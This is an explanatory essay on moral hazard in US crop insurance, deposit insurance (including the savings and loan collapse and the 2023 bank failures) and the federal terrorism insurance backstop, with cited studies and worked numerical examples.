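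Farm-level records are consistent with this. Regmi, Tack and Featherstone found in *Does crop insurance influence crop yield impacts of warming temperatures?* that insured corn on unirrigated Kansas farms was 38% more sensitive to extreme heat than uninsured corn. In their warming scenario, yields fell by 16.7% for insured corn and 11.8% for uninsured corn. According to AGDaily, researchers at North Carolina State University estimated that 1°C of warming would raise the year-to-year variability of a county's corn yields by 8.6 bushels an acre if 80% of its farmers had insurance, and by 6.2 bushels if 10% did.

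These studies share a weakness, because heat also affects who buys insurance. *Managing Heat Risk* (2026), a working paper that uses policy records from 1991 to 2019, found that farmers insure more land after heat damages their crops. Resources for the Future's *More Farmers Are Enrolling in Crop Insurance Due to Extreme Heat* estimates that insured corn and soybean land increases by 4.9% after heat reduces yields by 10%. Places where heat badly damages crops may therefore end up with more insurance, and a researcher could mistake this pattern for carelessness among insured farmers.

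Bhandari and Miao tried to get around this with county data from 1950 to 2022. They predicted each year's insurance from the previous year's claim payments, which encourage farmers to insure but should not directly affect the next harvest. They estimated that insured corn was 36% to 104% more sensitive to extreme heat than uninsured corn, depending on the period. The method is imperfect because a drought that triggers claims can also leave the soil dry for the next crop.

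The heat studies agree on the direction of the effect, which is better evidence of moral hazard than anyone has found among flood policyholders. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the studies do not show what farmers are doing differently. Some of the extra damage could come from planting on poorer land, although Bhandari and Miao cite a 2001 estimate that subsidised insurance increased the planted area of major crops by only 0.4%.

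### Three ways to keep farmers careful

The deductible is the simplest safeguard against moral hazard. At 75% coverage, the farmer bears losses of up to a quarter of the expected crop, so most moderate losses cost the farmer the same with or without insurance. But a farm can lose a fifth of its crop two years in a row and receive nothing, which is hard on a business with thin margins and large loans.

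The yield history works more slowly. If the farm harvests 60 bushels instead of 100, its ten-year average drops to 96 and its guarantee from 75 to 72. A farmer who skimps on fertiliser this year will therefore have a weaker policy for the next ten. Western Livestock Journal's *The moral hazard of crop insurance* reports a study, co-written by Cory Walters, in which moral hazard in the use of fertiliser and other inputs almost disappeared once the researchers took this effect into account. The study assumed that farmers plan ahead and want good cover next year, which is less likely for someone about to retire or go bankrupt.

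Yield histories also penalise bad luck as heavily as bad farming. Congress has softened this by letting farmers in some places pay a higher premium to leave out years when the whole county had a severe loss. In Rosch's example, this raises a farm's average from 100 to 110 bushels, and the payment after a harvest of 65 bushels from 10 bushels to 17.5. Farmers cannot leave out a year that was bad only on their own farm, so the exclusion does little to protect careless farmers.

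An index policy removes moral hazard almost entirely because it pays when a measure such as county yield or rainfall falls below a set level, whatever happens on the farm. A farmer who saves 10 bushels by spraying keeps the benefit of all 10, because one farm barely affects the county average. *Weather Indices for Designing Micro-Insurance Products for Small-Holder Farmers in the Tropics* notes that the insurer need not inspect individual farms, which makes the policies cheaper to run.

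The drawback for the farmer is basis risk, the chance that the index and the farm's own losses do not match. If hail flattens half of one farm's corn while the county has a normal year, a county policy pays nothing. *Risk, Agricultural Production, and Weather Index Insurance in Village India* (2021) found that weather explained only a small share of the variation in farmers' yields, and concluded that farmers there might sensibly refuse weather insurance at any price. American counties have larger and more uniform farms, so the mismatch should be smaller, but farmers still prefer policies on their own crops. In 2019 rainfall policies covered 37% of the programme's acres but only 2% of its insured value.

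Congress has instead made county coverage a cheap supplement. A farmer with 75% coverage can add a county policy that pays for losses between 75% and 86% of expected revenue, and up to 90% from 2027. According to the Risk Management Agency's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Amendment* (2025), the government's share of the premium rose from 65% to 80%. The supplement fills part of the deductible, but it does little to reduce the reward for careful farming because payments depend on the county's results.

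### Disaster aid did not go away

Congress expanded crop insurance in 1980 to replace disaster payments, but by 1994 it had still approved nearly $11bn in ad hoc disaster aid. When President Clinton signed the 2000 reform, he said that more affordable insurance should reduce the need for such aid (quoted in *The Politics and Economics of the U.S. Crop Insurance Program*). Congress then passed four more aid programmes by 2005, at a cost of about $10bn.

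Ad hoc disaster aid slowed after 2014, when Congress made several disaster programmes for livestock and fruit trees permanent, but picked up again with the 2017 hurricanes and wildfires. A second Congressional Research Service *Farm Bill Primer* (2026), on disaster assistance, counts almost $40bn of ad hoc funding for natural disasters between fiscal years 2018 and 2025. Most of the main crops were already insured by then, so low participation cannot explain this spending.

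Schnitkey, Paulson and colleagues (2026) report in *Farmer Support for Crop Farmers from Federal Programs* that crop farmers received an average of $15.8bn a year in federal money for 2015 to 2024. Crop insurance provided $5.6bn of this, net of farmers' premiums. Ad hoc disaster aid provided $2.1bn, and ad hoc economic aid, for trade disputes, the pandemic and low prices, provided $5.0bn. Disaster aid is a fair test of the claim that crop insurance replaces ad hoc aid, and farmers have received some for every crop year since 2017. Economic aid is a poor test, because crop insurance was never meant to cover a trade war or several years of low prices.

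Without insurance, the aid might have been larger still. But much of the recent money went to farmers who already had insurance. The latest programme provides about $16bn for losses in 2023 and 2024. Its first stage was for farmers who had already received an insurance payment (USDA, *Supplemental Disaster Relief Program (SDRP) for Crop Insurance Policyholders*, 2025). The second also covers insured losses that were too small to trigger a claim (USDA, 2025). In 2026 the government doubled the payment rate from 35% to 70% (FreshPlaza, *U.S. raises disaster payments to 70%*).

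The aid therefore refunds part of the deductible, and unlike the county supplement, it depends on the farm's own losses. A single unexpected payment would not change how anyone farms, but Schnitkey and colleagues worry that after so many years of payments, farmers have come to expect them.

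## Deposit insurance and the savings and loan collapse

A farmer with crop insurance still bears the first part of every loss, whereas a bank's owners can lose only the money they have put in. Any further loss falls on the depositors or on whoever insures them. The best-documented case of moral hazard among firms is the collapse of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mostly to people buying houses. More than a thousand of them failed between 1986 and 1995, and taxpayers bore about four-fifths of the cost.

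### Why runs defeat small insurance funds

A bank promises to repay depositors on demand but lends most of their money for years. Suppose a bank has $100m of deposits and $5m of its owners' capital, and holds $10m in cash and $95m in loans. If depositors withdraw $30m in one day, the bank pays out its cash and has to raise another $20m by selling loans quickly. At 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell $25m of loans, and the $5m loss wipes out the owners' capital. Anyone who suspects that others are about to withdraw therefore has reason to withdraw first, and that suspicion can cause a solvent bank to fail.

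Bank failures are correlated because a rise in interest rates or a regional slump weakens many banks at once, and news of one failure leads depositors to withdraw their money from others. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Congress then created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which began insuring bank deposits in 1934, and a similar agency for thrifts, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC).

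Some thrifts relied instead on smaller, state-based funds. In late 1984 eleven such funds covered about 650 thrifts, according to *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail* (Kane, 1989). The Ohio fund required members to keep about 2% of their deposits with it. Its largest member, Home State Savings Bank of Cincinnati, dealt heavily with ESM, a Florida securities firm that closed on 4 March 1985. The Cleveland Fed's *Unfoldings in Ohio* (1986) puts Home State's potential loss at about $145m, more than the thrift's capital and the fund's $130m combined.

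Depositors queued at Home State and then at other weak members of the fund. Ohio's governor temporarily closed all the members. They lost the money they had kept with the fund, about a third of their net worth. Horn (1985), the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, described that April how the bank lent to the thrifts and shipped them currency. Kane calls the run rational because the depositors who got their money out were right to doubt the fund.

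State officials could have acted much earlier. Examiners found Home State's dealings with ESM in 1980, when the losses were still small, and urged strong action. Successive superintendents delayed and approved new branches, while the fund approved every dividend that Home State asked to pay. Maryland's fund failed in May 1985 after a similar history, in which state examiners had uncovered considerable evidence of fraud at several large thrifts. Many depositors had assumed from their names and seals that the state backed the funds, and taxpayers in both states ended up paying for much of the damage.

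The panic also spread to federally insured depositors. Cooperman, Lee and Wolfe (1992) found that federally insured banks and thrifts in Ohio had to pay higher interest on six-month deposits for about seven weeks after the crisis began, and that riskier institutions paid larger premiums. Depositors apparently demand more interest from riskier institutions when they doubt a guarantee.

A national insurer backed by the Treasury can survive a failure the size of Home State's, but it is no better protected than Ohio was against officials who know that a firm is insolvent and leave it open.

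### The guarantee as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed that a deposit guarantee gives a bank's owners this right. If the bank's assets are worth more than its deposits, the owners repay the depositors and keep the difference. If the assets are worth less, the owners give them up and the insurer covers the gap, so the owners have in effect sold the assets to the insurer for the amount of the deposits.

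Economists already knew how to price a put option, from the formula that Black and Scholes published in 1973. Let V be the market value of the bank's assets and D its insured deposits. Let σ be the volatility of the assets, meaning the standard deviation of their annual return, and T the number of years until the insurer next examines the bank and can close it. With s = σ√T, the cost of the guarantee for each dollar of deposits is

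N(h + s) − (V/D) × N(h), where h = [ln(D/V) − s²/2] / s

and N is the cumulative normal distribution. As the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* puts it, the main inputs are the value of the assets and their volatility.

For a bank that the insurer examines once a year, the formula gives these costs per $100 of deposits:

| Owners' capital, as a share of assets | Volatility 3% | Volatility 6% |
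|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 cents | 67 cents |
| 2% | 45 cents | 153 cents |

For decades the standard federal premium was one-twelfth of 1% of deposits, or 8.3 cents per $100, regardless of how the bank invested the money. The safest bank in the table overpays slightly, while the riskiest pays about an eighteenth of what its guarantee costs, which amounts to a subsidy of about $14.5m a year for a bank with $1bn of deposits. A bank can obtain that subsidy by borrowing more against its capital, buying riskier assets, or both.

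Regulatory delay also raises the cost of the insurance. Volatility and time enter the formula only through σ√T, so leaving a bank alone for four years instead of one adds as much to the cost as doubling the volatility of its assets.

The model leaves out the prospect of future profits, which restrained bankers for a long time. Owners who expect steady profits for decades would lose them if their bank failed. Until the 1980s, federal rules capped the interest that banks and thrifts could pay depositors, and regulators limited new entrants, so a licence to take deposits was valuable in itself. This helps to explain why a flat premium did little visible harm for more than forty years.

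### What an insolvent thrift does with its last loan

Suppose a thrift must repay its depositors $100m next year and has only $95m to lend. It can make a safe loan that will pay back $98m, or finance a speculative property development that has a 30% chance of paying $130m and a 70% chance of paying $60m.

| | Safe loan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | $98m | $81m |
| Average amount the owners keep | $0 | $9m |
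| Average amount the insurer pays | $2m | $28m |

The safe loan returns $17m more than the gamble on average, but all of its $98m goes to depositors, leaving the owners with nothing. The gamble gives the owners a 30% chance of $30m, or $9m on average. The insurer loses $26m more on average than it would on the safe loan.

If the same thrift owed its depositors only $80m, the owners would keep $18m from the safe loan and an average of $15m from the gamble, so they would make the safe loan. With these numbers, they would switch to the gamble once deposits passed about $84m. The owners of the more indebted thrift don't need to be dishonest to gamble, because they have no stake left to lose and the flat premium doesn't reward caution.

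Insured depositors will not stop a thrift from gambling. A thrift that offers slightly more interest than its neighbours can attract as much insured money as it likes, and brokers will collect it from savers across the country. The thrift can then gamble with far more than it had, and its sound competitors have to pay higher interest too.

### How the collapse unfolded

Thrifts first lost their capital through the ordinary business Congress had set them up to do. They took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and made fixed-rate mortgages lasting up to 30 years. If interest rates rise from 6% to 12%, a new 30-year mortgage of $100,000 at 6% is worth about $58,000. When rates soared in the late 1970s and early 1980s, thrifts either lost deposits to better-paying investments or, as caps on deposit rates came off, paid depositors more than their mortgages earned.

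Congress and the regulators loosened the rules in the hope that insolvent thrifts would grow out of trouble, rather than closing them and admitting the losses. In 1980 Congress raised the limit on insured deposits from $40,000 to $100,000. Federal and state laws let thrifts make riskier loans, including loans on commercial property. Regulators cut the capital that owners had to hold and accepted accounting methods that overstated it. They also licensed many new thrifts, while the number of examiners fell for some years.

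A property boom followed, helped by a 1981 tax break for commercial real estate. Congress withdrew the tax break in 1986, when several regional economies, notably that of Texas, were already in trouble. Curry and Shibut found in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* that by the end of that year 441 thrifts were insolvent even on their own books, and another 533 had tangible capital of no more than 2% of assets. The two groups together held 47% of the industry's assets.

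FSLIC could not afford to close the insolvent thrifts. Its net worth fell from $4.6bn to minus $6.3bn during 1986. It dealt with 54 thrifts that year, 48 in 1987 and 185 in 1988, while the rest stayed open with a strong incentive to gamble. In 1987 Congress created a body to borrow for FSLIC, but it had raised only $8.2bn by the summer of 1989.

Kane thought officials delayed more to protect their careers than out of ignorance. An official who closed a large thrift would be blamed for the loss immediately, but one who waited might move to a better job before it came to light. In February 1989 he warned that FSLIC could collapse as the Ohio and Maryland funds had. That August, Congress abolished FSLIC, put $50bn into a clean-up and created the Resolution Trust Corporation to take over failed thrifts.

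The first official estimates were far too low. The government expected the new Resolution Trust Corporation to handle about 400 thrifts at a cost of about $50bn. Within a year it expected 700 or 800, and by June 1991 the official cost estimate was $100bn to $160bn. Examiners kept finding losses that the thrifts' reports had hidden. The corporation eventually took over 747 thrifts and lost $82.7bn on them.

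Curry and Shibut estimated the total cost of 1,043 thrift failures at $152.9bn, including FSLIC's losses and some forgone taxes. Taxpayers paid $123.8bn, or 81%, and the thrift industry paid the rest. Curry and Shibut left out interest on the money that the government borrowed, which some of the much larger figures in circulation include. Adding that interest would overstate the cost, just as adding mortgage interest would overstate the price of a house.

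Moral hazard caused only part of the losses. Curry and Shibut list ten causes, including interest rates, regional slumps and tax changes, but do not estimate how much of the cost each one caused. The first losses would have been large even if every thrift had behaved well, because regulation had steered thrifts into long fixed-rate loans. Deposit insurance and delay later let hundreds of firms with nothing to lose keep raising money and lending it.

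### Evidence from other banks

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely in those with explicit deposit insurance. The effect was stronger where governments had deregulated interest rates and institutions were weak, and where the insurance covered more, was backed by a fund and was run by the government.

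Such comparisons are difficult because governments may adopt deposit insurance when they already fear a crisis. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) largely avoid this problem in *Stealing Deposits* by studying eight American states that passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. The laws applied only to state-chartered banks because the Supreme Court ruled that nationally chartered banks could not join. Insured and uninsured banks therefore competed in the same towns, under the same laws and with the same harvests.

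Calomiris and Jaremski compared six of the insured states with their uninsured neighbours, using records from about 11,000 banks. They measured how insured banks changed once cover began, subtracted the change among national banks in the same state, and then subtracted the corresponding difference between state-chartered and national banks in neighbouring states. The first subtraction removes the effects of anything that affected the whole state, and the second removes the effects of anything that affected state-chartered banks across the region.

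Insured banks took deposits from nearby uninsured banks, lent out more of their assets, held less cash and kept their capital close to the legal minimum. Depositors watched the soundness of uninsured banks carefully but seemed to ignore it at insured ones. The insured banks were in effect betting that the high crop prices of the First World War would last. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the state systems collapsed and depositors lost money.

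Nebraska and South Dakota provide a further check. Both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909 that did not take effect until new legislation in 1911 and 1915. If some hidden local trend had produced both the laws and the growth of state banks, deposits should have jumped in 1909, but they jumped only after the insurance took effect.

This is stronger evidence than any study of flood or crop insurance has produced. However, the economist Aldunate used a similar design on three pairs of states and found faster deposit growth but no extra risk-taking. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the difference to his small sample and short period. The states' funds were also weak, with small premiums and limited powers to raise more, so the effect may differ in size under a well-supervised national scheme. *Deposit Insurance Adoption and Bank Risk-Taking*, a 2013 study, found that banks' capital ratios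 fell by about 15% after countries introduced insurance, but that large, systemic and highly indebted banks did not respond, perhaps because they already expected a rescue.

Deposit insurance largely ended ordinary bank runs. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933, and fewer than a hundred did in 1934. In a later study, Demirgüç-Kunt, Deniz Anginer and Min Zhu found that generous insurance made banks riskier in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, but that banks in countries with insurance were safer during it. The harm in calm years was larger overall than the benefit during the crisis, but good supervision reduced that harm.

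### The 1991 repair and its erosion

Congress tried to supply that supervision in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. The act required the FDIC to replace its flat premium with one that rose with risk, and it took away much of regulators' freedom to delay action. As a bank's capital falls through successive thresholds, regulators must restrict its dividends, growth and other activities. Once tangible capital drops to 2% of assets, they normally have to close the bank within 90 days, while some capital should remain to absorb losses. Under that rule, all 974 of the weak thrifts that Curry and Shibut counted at the end of 1986 would have faced closure by the following spring.

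Most banks stopped paying risk-based premiums in the 1990s. By the middle of the decade the fund for banks had reached its legal target of 1.25% of insured deposits, and in 1996 Congress barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, well-run banks while the fund stayed at or above that target. More than 90% of banks then paid nothing until 2007. Banks with the same good rating paid nothing whether they were cautious or reckless, and new banks could gather billions in insured deposits without ever having contributed to the fund.

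The FDIC's deposit insurance fund collected almost nothing in the years before the 2008 crisis, when banks could most easily have paid. Its balance fell to minus $20.9bn by the end of 2009, and the FDIC had to make banks pay three years of premiums in advance.

Early closure worked less well than its designers hoped. GAO concluded in 2011 that it had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. The trigger depends on reported capital, which usually falls only after a bank's loans have gone bad. Kane had made a similar point about thrifts, and wanted regulators to use market values instead of accounting ones.

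Today's premiums partly reflect risk. Established community banks pay between 5 and 32 cents per $100, depending on their finances and supervisory ratings, according to the Kansas City Fed. The riskiest pay about six times as much as the safest, whereas the cost of the guarantee in the put-option table varies by a factor of 28.

Political pressure to cut premiums when the fund looks healthy has returned. The fund held $145.3bn in June 2025, or 1.36% of insured deposits, just above the legal minimum of 1.35% (Reg Report, *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund*, 2025). The FDIC's long-run target is 2%, which its staff recommended keeping in *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026* (Felton, 2025). In June 2026 the FDIC nevertheless proposed premium cuts that would save banks about $4bn a year. Its chairman, Travis Hill, said the cuts reflected progress in rebuilding the fund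 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

The proposal would cut the starting rate by two cents for small banks and one cent for large ones, leaving the gap between safe and risky banks of the same size almost unchanged. Large banks could earn up to one more cent off by preparing the information the FDIC would need to sell them after a failure. Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report June 2026* (2026) describes this as turning a legal requirement into an optional step with a financial incentive. Comments closed on 31 August.

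### March 2023 and after

Silicon Valley Bank repeated the thrifts' original mistake. It had put a large share of its deposits into long-dated bonds when interest rates were low, and by the end of 2022 the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15bn in value, nearly as much as its $16bn of capital. Accounting rules let the bank leave those losses out of its regulatory capital, so it counted as well capitalised and never triggered the 1991 thresholds.

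About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8bn loss on bond sales, and the next day customers withdrew $42bn. Regulators closed it on 10 March and closed Signature Bank in New York two days later. The FDIC Improvement Act of 1991 requires the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, which usually leaves large depositors to bear some loss, but it allows an exception when that would endanger the financial system. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC used the exception to protect every depositor at both banks, while shareholders lost their money.

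Large depositors monitored the bank poorly. Its published accounts showed the paper losses for months, but depositors ignored them and then left en masse within two days. This is evidence against the idea that limiting insurance will lead depositors to keep banks cautious, although Calomiris and Jaremski found that uninsured depositors did so in small farming towns a century ago.

In late 2023, the FDIC put the cost of covering the uninsured deposits at about $16bn. It recovered the money from banks rather than taxpayers, through a special assessment on those with more than $5bn of uninsured deposits, which had benefited most from the restored calm. The community banks' association notes that the vast majority of its members were exempt (ICBA, 2026). But because nobody had priced the guarantee in advance, Silicon Valley Bank had never paid for the protection its customers received.

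The legal limit remains $250,000. Because the exception applies only when a failure threatens the whole system, large depositors have reason to think their money is safer in a big bank than in a small one, so small banks have pressed for help. A housing law passed in July 2026 lets them use more reciprocal deposits, Williams (2026) reported in *Community banks notch rare victory in housing package* shortly before the law took effect. In these arrangements, banks swap pieces of large deposits. A company with $5m can leave it with one local bank, which spreads it over twenty banks in insured pieces of $250,000 and receives the same amount of other customers' money in return. The company then has no reason to check whether any of the twenty banks is sound.

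Ludwig (2026) argues in *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks* that two decades of evidence support the change and that Congress should do more to protect depositors. On 17 November, the FDIC proposed rules for another part of the law, which covers deposits that custodians hold for other people (EconoTimes, *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice*, 2026).

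A group of community banks also plans to sell private insurance on deposits above the limit. Wack (2026), in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, reports that sceptics point to the spotty history of such schemes. Ohio's and Maryland's funds make up much of that history. Higher interest rates would hurt many of a new fund's members at once. American banks had $486bn of paper losses on their securities in the third quarter of 2026, the most for more than two years (EconoTimes, *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized*, 2026).

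## Terrorism insurance after September 11

In 2002, Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance. American insurers pay nothing for this cover in advance, unlike banks, which prepay for deposit insurance. If an attack costs insurers more than a set amount, the Treasury pays most of the excess and then recovers money through a surcharge on business insurance policies nationwide. The Treasury has not yet paid a claim.

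### Why the cover vanished

Before September 2001, business insurance policies generally did not exclude terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $59bn in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid roughly two-thirds of it, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. Insurers would have had to bear all of the next loss themselves, so they asked state regulators to let them exclude terrorism too. Most regulators had agreed by early 2002, according to Hemenway's *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026).

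A single attack can cause deaths, property damage and lost business among hundreds of an insurer's customers on a few city blocks, so the losses are as correlated as those on a flood plain. Too few large attacks have occurred to estimate the chance of another. Unlike hurricanes, attackers also choose their targets and can respond to what owners and insurers do.

Insurers could not exclude terrorism from every policy, because state laws require workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work, to cover it without limit. An insurer that wanted to avoid the risk in a large office tower had to refuse the employer altogether. Property owners could not get terrorism cover, and lenders were reluctant to finance buildings without it.

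The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most commercial lines, on much the same terms as their other cover. In return, the Treasury shares the largest losses. Businesses can decline the cover, and federal law does not limit its price. Congress meant the programme to last three years, while private insurers recovered and learned to price the risk.

### A claim, step by step

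The Treasury pays only if its Secretary certifies an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States and form part of an effort to coerce the public or the government. It must also cause at least $5m of insurance losses. Acts in a war declared by Congress do not count, except for workers' compensation.

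The programme pays only if insurers' combined losses from certified acts reach $200m in the calendar year. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before in the lines the programme covers. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.

Suppose an attack causes $10bn of insured losses, which fall equally on ten insurers. Each insurer earned $2bn of eligible premiums the year before.

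| | Each insurer | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | $1,000m | $10bn |
| Deductible (20% of $2bn) | $400m | $4bn |
| Insurer's 20% of the remaining $600m | $120m | $1.2bn |
| Treasury's 80% of the remaining $600m | $480m | $4.8bn |

The insurers bear $5.2bn and the Treasury $4.8bn. The Treasury must then recover its payments, plus 40%, if insurers' own payments fall far enough below a benchmark, which is the three-year average of all insurers' combined deductibles and stands at $58.7bn for 2026. Here the Treasury would have to collect $6.72bn, about 2% of the $327bn that insurers earned in eligible premiums in 2025. It would do so through a surcharge on every policy in the eligible lines, including those of businesses that had declined terrorism cover.

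After a much larger attack, recovering the federal share becomes partly or wholly optional, so taxpayers could permanently bear some of it. Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to pay insured losses above $100bn in a year. If insured losses came to $150bn, policyholders would receive on average two-thirds of their claims, and the Treasury would decide how to divide the money.

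The $200m trigger can leave a small insurer without federal money even when its losses exceed its deductible. An insurer with $50m of eligible premiums has a deductible of $10m. If it loses $100m in an attack that costs the whole industry $150m, it receives no federal money, because total losses are below the trigger. It needs private reinsurance for that case, and the Treasury found that some small insurers do not buy enough.

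### Disputes over certification

No Treasury Secretary has certified an attack. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing was never certified, although President Obama had called it an act of terrorism.

Certification can matter even when no insurer is close to its deductible. Many businesses that declined terrorism cover have policies that exclude only certified acts. Such a business may be able to claim for an attack under its ordinary policy, but if the Secretary certifies the attack, the insurer can refuse the claim. Certifying a small attack may therefore hurt some of the victims without sending federal money to anyone.

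Some businesses avoid the problem by buying a separate terrorism policy that pays whether or not the Secretary certifies the attack. The Treasury does not share losses on these policies. Insurers collected $212m in premiums on them in 2025, about a quarter of the market for policies that cover only terrorism. They cost $54,731 on average, compared with $45,044 for the policies that the programme supports. The Treasury could not tell how much of the difference was due to the lack of federal support and how much to larger or riskier buildings.

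### How free cover can make insurers careless

A private reinsurer charges an insurer more for taking on more risk, but the Treasury does not. The federal share of losses can therefore reward an insurer for putting too many of its policies in one place, even though insurers normally need to spread their risks.

Suppose an insurer with a $400m deductible already covers a $400m tower and can also insure a $500m tower, either next door or in another city. Each place has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that destroys everything the insurer covers there.

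| Where the second tower stands | Insurer's extra cost if an attack destroys it | Extra expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Next door, with the programme | $100m | $100,000 |
| Another city, with the programme | $420m | $420,000 |
| Either place, without the programme | $500m | $500,000 |

If an insurer covers two towers that stand together, the loss on the first uses up the deductible and the Treasury pays 80% of the loss on the second. If the towers are in different cities, a separate deductible usually applies to an attack on the second. The programme therefore makes insuring neighbouring towers look about four times cheaper. Without it, the expected cost would be the same either way, but neighbouring towers would expose the insurer to a $900m loss, so it would need more capital and would charge more.

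Moral hazard is limited because an insurer still has to survive its deductible, and because the rating agency A.M. Best examines insurers' terrorism exposure in 26 metropolitan areas. Those areas held 34% of the property cover under the programme in 2023 and 32% in 2025, so cover has not been shifting towards the big cities. But these are industry totals, and individual insurers could still have too much exposure on one block.

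The weakness is clearest among captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. The deductible depends on premiums rather than the amount at risk, and captives collect little in premiums for the cover they provide. A captive that earned $5m in premiums last year has a deductible of $1m. If an attack destroys its owner's $500m plant, the Treasury pays $399m.

The Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from two hypothetical attacks. In the first, on Newark, New Jersey, the Treasury would pay $281m, of which $276m would go to captives, although they earn only about 5% of eligible premiums. In the second, a combined bombing and cyberattack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, federal money would cover 48% of captives' losses and about 26% of other insurers'. After either attack, other businesses would repay, through the surcharge, money that had mostly or disproportionately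 benefited the owners of captives.

### Britain and France charge in advance

The British government helped insurers set up Pool Re in 1993, after Irish Republican Army bombs in the City of London led reinsurers to withdraw. Insurers pay Pool Re a premium for the terrorism risk they pass to it. Pool Re keeps the surplus as a reserve and pays the government for a guarantee in case the reserve runs out. France's GAREAT, founded after the September 2001 attacks, also collects premiums from its members and has a state guarantee.

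If the insurer had to pay $400,000 a year in advance for the federal share of the second tower's risk, its expected cost would be $500,000, the same as without the programme, and the discount for concentration would disappear. A flat charge per policy would leave most of the discount in place.

Premiums also build up a fund that the pools can use to buy more protection. Pool Re has bought almost £3bn of cover from private reinsurers and investors, and GAREAT has bought €2.3bn. Pool Re's cover includes a £100m catastrophe bond and GAREAT's includes a €100m one, and investors in these bonds lose their money if a large enough attack occurs. Private investors therefore bear losses after the pools and before the two governments.

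The American design has some advantages. Congress has no fund to raid and no healthy balance to justify a premium cut, as it had with deposit insurance. The government also doesn't have to set a price for a risk that nobody can estimate well, because it recovers what it spent, plus 40%. However, the people who pay the surcharge may have had nothing to do with the risk, and the insurers that took the risk had no reason to limit it on the government's behalf.

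### When one owner's precautions endanger another

In every programme discussed so far, the worry has been that insured people take too little care. With terrorism, some precautions may do more harm than good. Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani argued in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (2005) that protecting one building can lead attackers to choose a less protected one.

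Suppose an attacker will strike one of two similar towers and prefers the easier target. Each owner can install barriers for $1m a year. If only one does, the attacker goes to the other tower. Both owners therefore install barriers, which leaves each tower as likely to be struck as before and wastes $2m a year. Subsidised insurance gives each owner less reason to be the safer of the two, so it can reduce the waste. Lakdawalla and Zanjani used this argument to explain why governments stepped in more forcefully for terrorism than for other catastrophes. They also thought that visible retreat, such as abandoning a famous building, could harm the whole country.

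The argument applies only to precautions that divert an attack to another target. Shatterproof windows and rehearsed evacuations reduce the harm from an attack, and some attackers may give up if every likely target is well protected. The state can also protect whole districts without merely shifting the danger from one owner to another. The argument is a good reason not to count every missing barrier as moral hazard, but it does not justify letting insurers concentrate their risks without charge.

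### Who buys, and at what price

The Act achieved Congress's main aim. The share of business policies that included terrorism cover rose from about 27% in 2003 to about 60% by 2006 and 76% in 2025. The 2025 figure excludes workers' compensation, where cover is compulsory.

Cover is also cheap. When insurers charge separately for terrorism within a wider policy, the charge has averaged between 2.3% and 2.8% of the total premium since 2023. Policies accounting for around 31% of premiums include it at no extra charge. Businesses that insurers consider likely targets pay far more. In 2025, a policy covering only terrorism cost about $554 per $1m of cover under the programme, compared with $27 as part of a wider policy. Prices therefore reflect risk to some extent, though insurers have no federal charge to pass on.

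Aon, an insurance broker, told the Treasury that the price of terrorism cover for property had fallen by about 80% since the programme began. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since the country has not suffered another attack on the scale of 2001.

Large buyers have become less interested in terrorism cover. Policies that include it accounted for 75% of insured property value in 2018 but 41% in 2025. Their share of premiums fell much less, from 63% to 56%, and their share of liability cover rose. The Treasury could not fully explain the drop in the property share, though some of it may be due to businesses moving their cover to other types of insurer. If the 41% figure is accurate, less than half of the property value in the programme's lines would be covered in a terrorist attack, and owners without cover would probably ask Congress for relief.

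### Would private cover have returned without the Act?

Reinsurers have returned to the terrorism market. Treasury estimates put the private reinsurance available for American terrorism risk at $4bn to $6bn in 2005 and $6bn to $8bn in 2014. In 2023, insurers other than captives reported buying $76.6bn. The older figures are estimates of what the market could supply and the newer one is the total that insurers bought, so the growth is smaller than it looks, but it is still large.

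Sceptics point to this recovery and argue that insurers will not buy protection from a reinsurer if the government gives it to them for nothing, so a shortage of private cover for the largest losses does not show that the market cannot supply it. The policies that pay without certification also show that some insurers will sell terrorism cover with no federal help, though their $212m is a small part of the roughly $4.7bn that insurers earned from terrorism cover in 2025.

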